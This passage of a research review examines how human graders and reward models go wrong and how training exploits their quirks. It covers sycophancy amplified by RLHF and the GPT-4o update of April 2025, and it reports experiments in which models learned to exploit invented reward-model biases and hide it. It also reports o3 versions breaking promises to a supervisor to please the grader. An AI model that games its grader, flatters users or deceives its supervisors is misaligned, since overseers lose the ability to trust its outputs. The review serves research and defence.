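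Part of the problem may be central tendency, meaning that the models' marks cluster too close to the middle of the scale. On average, the models marked the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points higher than the human graders had and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Some of this difference would appear even without central tendency, since the top fifth by human marks includes essays whose graders were too generous. To test for this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one grader's marks and compared the models' marks with the other grader's. The pattern remained on two of the four sets, vanished on one and reversed on another.

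A model that uses a narrower range of scores than human graders can appear biased against a group whose essays are stronger than average. In an ETS test described by The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o gave 13,121 school essays an average of 2.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 from human graders. The gap was a quarter of a point wider for Asian American students, but human graders had given their essays an average of 4.3. A model that is harsher on strong essays would produce a wider gap for this group without responding to ethnicity. If GPT-4o's scores rose by only about 0.6 points for each point in the human scores, that would account for the whole extra quarter point. Comparing Asian American students with others whose essays had similar human scores would help separate the two explanations.

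Sunkavalli found that when models and two human graders marked the same English essays for the same qualities, no model had more halo than the more affected grader. An earlier comparison, in which the models appeared to have more halo than trained graders, was misleading because the models and graders had marked different exams. In a further test on the Brazilian essays, asking for each mark in a separate request cut the models' median halo from 0.31 to 0.16.

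### Which faults came from the graders

The evidence against the scorers is strongest for nonsense and irrelevant text. Cahill and colleagues assume that human graders would give BABEL essays low marks, which is hard to doubt. Rare words also have opposite effects in e-rater and in the neural networks, which suggests that at least one of these effects came from how developers built the scorer.

Halo is the clearest fault in the graders themselves. In Sunkavalli's comparison on the same essays, the human graders' halo ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, but it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people, so its size is uncertain. A scorer trained to predict their separate marks for spelling and argument could learn this halo.

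Most of the other audits used the graders' marks as the standard, so they weren't designed to find faults in graders. ETS (2013) acknowledged that little research had been published on how graders think as they mark, and warned that this gap could undermine confidence in scores from machines that imitate them.

Length is the most important unresolved case. E-rater gives longer essays higher scores, which may be because graders overvalue length or because better writers produce more in the time allowed. Kabra and colleagues found that people penalise repeated sentences, but a student who pads an essay usually adds new sentences that are relevant and say very little. An auditor could test whether graders reward such padding by giving the original essays to one group of graders and padded versions to another.

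## Predicting what training will exploit, and choosing a repair

A policy in training usually has to use a trick by chance before it can learn that the trick earns reward. For example, the reward model Skywork-V2-8B gives a bonus for triple spaces between words, but a policy that never produces them will never receive that bonus. An auditor with a list of confirmed quirks therefore still has to work out which ones training is likely to exploit and which are worth repairing.

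### What decides whether a quirk spreads

Whether training will exploit a feature depends on how much reward the feature adds, how often the policy already produces it, how easily the policy can produce more of it, and how hard the developers optimise.

The simplest kind of optimisation is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers open with praise for the user, and praise adds half a standard deviation to the reward. The standard deviation here is the spread of rewards among the policy's answers to the same prompt. If rewards follow a bell curve with the same spread with or without praise, the share of praise among the winners of best-of-16 is

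16 × 0.1 × ∫ φ(x − 0.5) × [0.9 Φ(x) + 0.1 Φ(x − 0.5)]¹⁵ dx = 0.20

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of its area below x. The square bracket is the chance that one rival answer scores below x, and raising it to the 15th power gives the chance that all 15 rivals do. Each answer with praise wins 12.6% of the time and each answer without it wins 5.5% of the time. If praise made no difference, every answer would win 6.25% of the time. Selection therefore doubles the share of answers with praise from 10% to 20%. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

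| Share before selection | Extra reward (standard deviations) | Answers to choose from | Share among winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 16 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 64 | 25% |
| 10% | 1 | 16 | 34% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 16 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 16 | 0.2% |

In this example, doubling the bonus matters more than quadrupling the number of answers. A rare feature stays rare because about 98% of batches of 16 don't contain it.

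Reinforcement learning can go much further, because it changes the policy instead of filtering its answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual arrangement, in which developers maximise reward but penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. Their result implies that, for the ideal policy under this arrangement,

odds of the feature after training = odds before training × m₁/m₀

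where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting policy's answers with the feature, m₀ is the same average over its answers without it, and r is the reward. The number β measures how hard the developers optimise. If the feature simply adds δ to the reward, m₁/m₀ is e^(βδ). With a bonus of half a standard deviation, β = 2 raises the share of praise from 10% to 23%, and β = 8 raises it to 86%.

The average reward of flattering answers doesn't always determine whether training makes flattery more or less common. Exponential weighting favours the highest rewards, so a few flattering answers with exceptional scores can make flattery spread even if most score badly. Shapira and colleagues point out that this can reverse the direction of change as optimisation gets stronger.

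The formula also assumes that the policy can move to any mixture of answers, which a real policy can't do. Opening every answer with praise probably takes only a small change to the model, while getting more facts right takes knowledge it may not have. If a reward model rewards both confidence and accuracy, confidence is easier to increase.

Before using these formulas, an auditor has to divide R(A), the average change in reward from adding a feature, by the spread of rewards among a policy's answers to the same prompt. A gain of one point is large if those rewards usually differ by half a point, but small if they usually differ by five.

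### Features that spread without earning anything

A feature can spread even if R(A) is zero, provided that it tends to appear in answers that earn reward for another reason. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes between generations. For a feature that anyone can read off the text,

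change in the feature's average level = covariance of ω and s

where s is the amount of the feature in an answer and ω is the factor by which a training step changed that answer's probability. If training makes answers with the feature more likely than average, the feature spreads, whatever the reason. If no answer has the feature, s never varies and the covariance is zero.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs at each level produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When hints were right 25% of the time or less, no run did. At the higher levels, following hints usually earned reward because the hints were usually right, although nobody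 had designed the reward to encourage agreement. An auditor who checked the reward only for an agreement bonus would have missed this incentive.

Calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the step, so the Price equation isn't a forecast and is better suited to monitoring a training run in progress.

A policy can also bias the reward model through the answers it contributes to the preference data. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then ranked the policy's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.1%. Human raters gave similar results. A reward model trained on these pairs scored the version mentioning AI higher in 77% of new pairs with otherwise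 similar content.

When two answers differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79% of the time. So the fault arose in the reward model, even though every label was reasonable. Best-of-16 selection then raised the share of answers with the word from 20% to 60%. In the bell-curve example, that increase would require a bonus of about 1.1 standard deviations. Here, that bonus includes the real difference in quality. Reinforcement learning raised the share to nearly 100%.

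Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the word to answer quality, so their results don't show how often such a link arises by accident. When they made answers with and without the word equally good, the word did not spread. Using reward models trained elsewhere didn't stop the spread, because the answers with the word were better. Including answers from other policies in the preference data might weaken the link, but only if those answers were as good as the ones that mention AI.

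### Checking predictions against what policies do

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. They used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The team then applied best-of-N selection to a different language model's answers. Agreement with the user's mistake rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the others. This is encouraging for auditors because the gap was measured beforehand, on another model's replies. However, the gap predicted only the direction of change, and the test involved selection, not training.

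It is hard to find a clear case in which an audit identified an evaluator's quirk and a policy then learned it in training. Two studies that share some researchers come close. *One Bias After Another*, published in March 2026, reported that Skywork-V2-8B and four other reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. In May, *Reward Bias Substitution* described a small chatbot that became more confident when trained with Skywork-V2-8B. But the first study didn't predict what a policy would learn, and the second wasn't designed to test such a prediction.

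With ordinary training, the chatbot's stated confidence didn't change, so the quirk was present but training didn't exploit it. Confidence rose only when the researchers added a penalty for length. The heavier of two penalties shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same.

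The researchers call this bias substitution. When longer answers no longer increase reward, the policy learns other ways to increase it, and dropping a hedge shortens an answer and makes it sound more confident. The rise in confidence was small, and the shorter answers themselves may have caused part of the loss of accuracy. But a developer who checked only answer length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

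The usual checks on a reward model can miss such problems because they use a fixed sample of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-examined a published method that removes the link between length and reward. On a pooled sample of answers to many prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt. In those comparisons, all four leading reward models now favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had originally favoured either longer or shorter answers. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers, and one became 3.6 points less accurate at picking the right answer.

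The paper also proves that no score calculated on a fixed sample can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even if the score uses each answer's true quality. The proof keeps the sample, the reward model and the repair the same, and changes only the policy from which training starts. With one starting policy the repair succeeds, with another it succeeds but increases a second bias, with a third it shifts the bias and does no good overall, and with a fourth it overcorrects. None of the 30 published repairs the researchers surveyed came with enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes. The researchers recommend testing a repaired reward model on at least two starting policies, using best-of-N selection or a short training run, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality.

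### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of a policy learning to please its evaluators is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. If this account is right, an audit of either signal alone could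 have missed the danger, because the outcome depended on their relative weights.

The checks before release used much the same kind of evidence as the training. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the measures in such trials include thumbs-up ratings and users' choices between answers. If users enjoy flattery, both the reward and the trial will favour it. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

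*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used smaller experiments, with four test environments in which models could learn shortcuts, such as copying text to raise an automatic score. Here too, ordinary performance held steady or improved in some cases while the shortcut became more common.

### Policies that learn what the grader wants

The policies discussed so far had to produce a feature by chance before training could reinforce it, but a policy trained on text about its grader may not need to. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models. The biases, which were fictional (*Diff Mining*, 2026), included a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

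*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a public model. The researchers rewarded the model for exploiting 46 of the biases and removed every example involving another five. The model began to exploit those five more often as well. It seems to have learned a general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly, and it got those beliefs from the documents. A version that only imitated high-scoring answers, without comparing them with low-scoring ones, generalised less well. Because the researchers set out to create this behaviour and rewarded it directly, the experiment shows that it is possible but not that ordinary training produces it.

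*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar tendency in a model that nobody had trained to have it. The team took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The team then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

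| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model sided with the grader rather than its developers, and the late version did so much more strongly. If it had followed its developers' wishes, it would have broken the promise more often in the second case, when the leadership wanted the task finished. Across 14 coding tests about matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also tended to side with the grader more as training went on. Its choices changed little when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader.

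The increase was uneven across tests, and the documents stated the grader's preferences more clearly than a model would normally learn them. But the result weakens the protection that rarity gives, because a policy that predicts what its grader rewards can produce a feature on purpose, even if it has almost never done so before. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a simple mathematical model, suggests why varied training might favour such a policy. Exploiting a quirk raises reward only with graders that have that quirk, while predicting what the grader rewards can raise it everywhere. In this model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough.

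### Matching the repair to the fault

The right repair depends on whether the fault lies in the evaluator or the model, and on what kind of fault it is.

| What the audit found | Repair to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators respond to something irrelevant | Hide it, or change the instructions or the choice of evaluators | Some features are part of the item |
| Evaluators overlook a serious flaw | Add an expert or automatic check | It catches only what someone thought to check |
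| Evaluators contradict each other or their own criteria | Send unusual reviews for a second look | It misses faults that everyone shares |
| Only the reward model has the fault | Correct the reward model or retrain it | Training may exploit another feature instead |

Hiding information works best for details such as authors' names, which changed reviewers' preferences at WSDM. A developer can't hide flattery from the person judging an answer, but can have someone else judge it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who judge replies to their own prompts may favour agreement because they believe the mistakes in those prompts. They predict, but haven't tested, that independent raters would produce less sycophantic reward models. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings would be a good place to start testing this, because they come from the people who wrote the prompts.

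Changing the instructions takes little work and makes sense if evaluators notice a flaw but don't know how much it should count. It is less likely to help with errors they lack the time or knowledge to find. For those, a developer needs a specialist, an answer key or a program that tests the result. These checks take more work, so it makes sense to use them where raters most often miss errors, such as in assertive answers to factual questions. The GPT-4o case suggests that someone must also have the authority to act on what the experts find. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if user trials look good.

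A second look is a natural remedy for inconsistency, because only the unusual cases need extra work. In Kitch and Shah's analysis, flagging the 1% of reviews with the largest gaps would mean about 760 second looks, which is manageable for a large conference. A conference could test whether such alerts improve decisions by sending them for a random half of the flagged reviews.

### Correcting the reward model

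Changing the reward model makes sense if the raters are sound, and it may also be the quickest option if they aren't. The most direct method is to subtract a penalty. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy more common:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

If praise adds half a standard deviation to every reward, the penalty is also half a standard deviation, however hard the developers optimise. Praise then stays at 10% of answers, so the penalty prevents an increase but doesn't remove existing praise. To penalise sycophancy, the developers also need to detect when the policy is agreeing with a false belief. Agreement can be subtle, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

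*One Bias After Another* instead removes the feature from the reward model's internal calculations. The researchers feed the model pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a hedge, and record the list of numbers that it computes for each text just before the score. The difference between the two groups' averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. For any new answer with internal numbers h, they then calculate the score from

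h − (p · h) p

which no longer varies along that direction.

The correction worked fairly well for biases involving length, uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. Before it was applied, adding a hedge to the right answer reduced the five reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The correction reduced this drop in all five. For length, it had to work in both directions. An older model rewarded long answers, while several newer ones preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, apparently because earlier attempts to remove length bias had gone too far. The correction for position clearly helped only three of the five models.

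Sycophancy was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to questions that the reward models could answer correctly by themselves, the models preferred the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this but caused other problems, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. An honest assistant should agree with some users and not others, so agreement can't simply be removed the way a preference for long answers can. The researchers also count sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models among the harder biases to remove, although its correlation with reward was only about 0.1 on average.

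The corrections barely reduced average accuracy on RewardBench2, which fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all of them in place. The formal test of harmlessness was lenient, since it allowed a loss of five points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's public ranking. The length correction also passed a best-of-64 test, which is closer to real use, and improved the chosen answers for four of the five models. For general prompts, though, the researchers derived a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics problems.

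A milder method may achieve less. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find the individual units in a reward model that track length, bold text, exclamation marks and two other features of style, and fix each unit at its median value. On one reward model, they compared this with a simple length penalty:

| Method | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Accuracy when the better answer is shorter | Average answer length after training a chatbot |
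|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 95.1% | 77.9% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 1,881 |
| Fixed units | 95.3% | 78.0% | 2,345 |

Shinoda and colleagues stress that their method avoids the penalty's trade-off. It does here, but it also barely changes the bias. The penalty gained seven points in one column and lost less than two in the other. But chatbots trained with the penalty won fewer comparisons against a rival model overall, and won more only after an adjustment for length. The better method therefore depends on how long the developer thinks users really want responses to be.

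Bias substitution is a reason to repeat the search for quirks after any correction, using answers that the new reward model selects.

### Helping people to game the evaluator

Anyone who wants to influence an evaluator's verdicts can use a model that predicts them. An author with a good model of a conference's reviewers could write 16 versions of an abstract and submit the one with the highest predicted score. This is best-of-16 selection, and it would favour abstracts that appeal to the reviewers' quirks as well as those that are really better.

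How much harm comes from training against a learned model of an evaluator depends on the evaluator. A student who practises with a model of the graders will learn to write better if the graders reward clear arguments and accurate evidence, but will learn to use rare words if the graders reward those. Repairing the evaluator's faults therefore makes the model more useful for teaching and less useful for cheating.

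Keeping the model secret makes it somewhat harder for people to game the evaluator, since they otherwise get few chances to learn what it favors. Secrecy helps much less against a policy in training, which receives scores for a huge number of answers and can discover quirks without any report of them. For a developer, the policy is the most persistent source of gaming, and if the developer doesn't look for quirks, training can exploit them unchecked.

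Publishing the results carries a risk, because future language models may be trained on them. The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues shows that a model can use written descriptions of biases, and Højmark and colleagues found that what a model believes about its grader can change whether it keeps a promise. Both teams trained their models specifically on documents about graders, whereas real audit reports, which neither team tested, would make up a tiny part of the training data. Still, some precautions take little effort. An auditor can repair a fault before describing it in detail, as security researchers often do with software, and can keep the test pairs out of public datasets. The auditor can also leave a few confirmed quirks out of both the report and the repair. If a policy later starts to exploit those too, it is probably still finding ways to raise its score from the grader.
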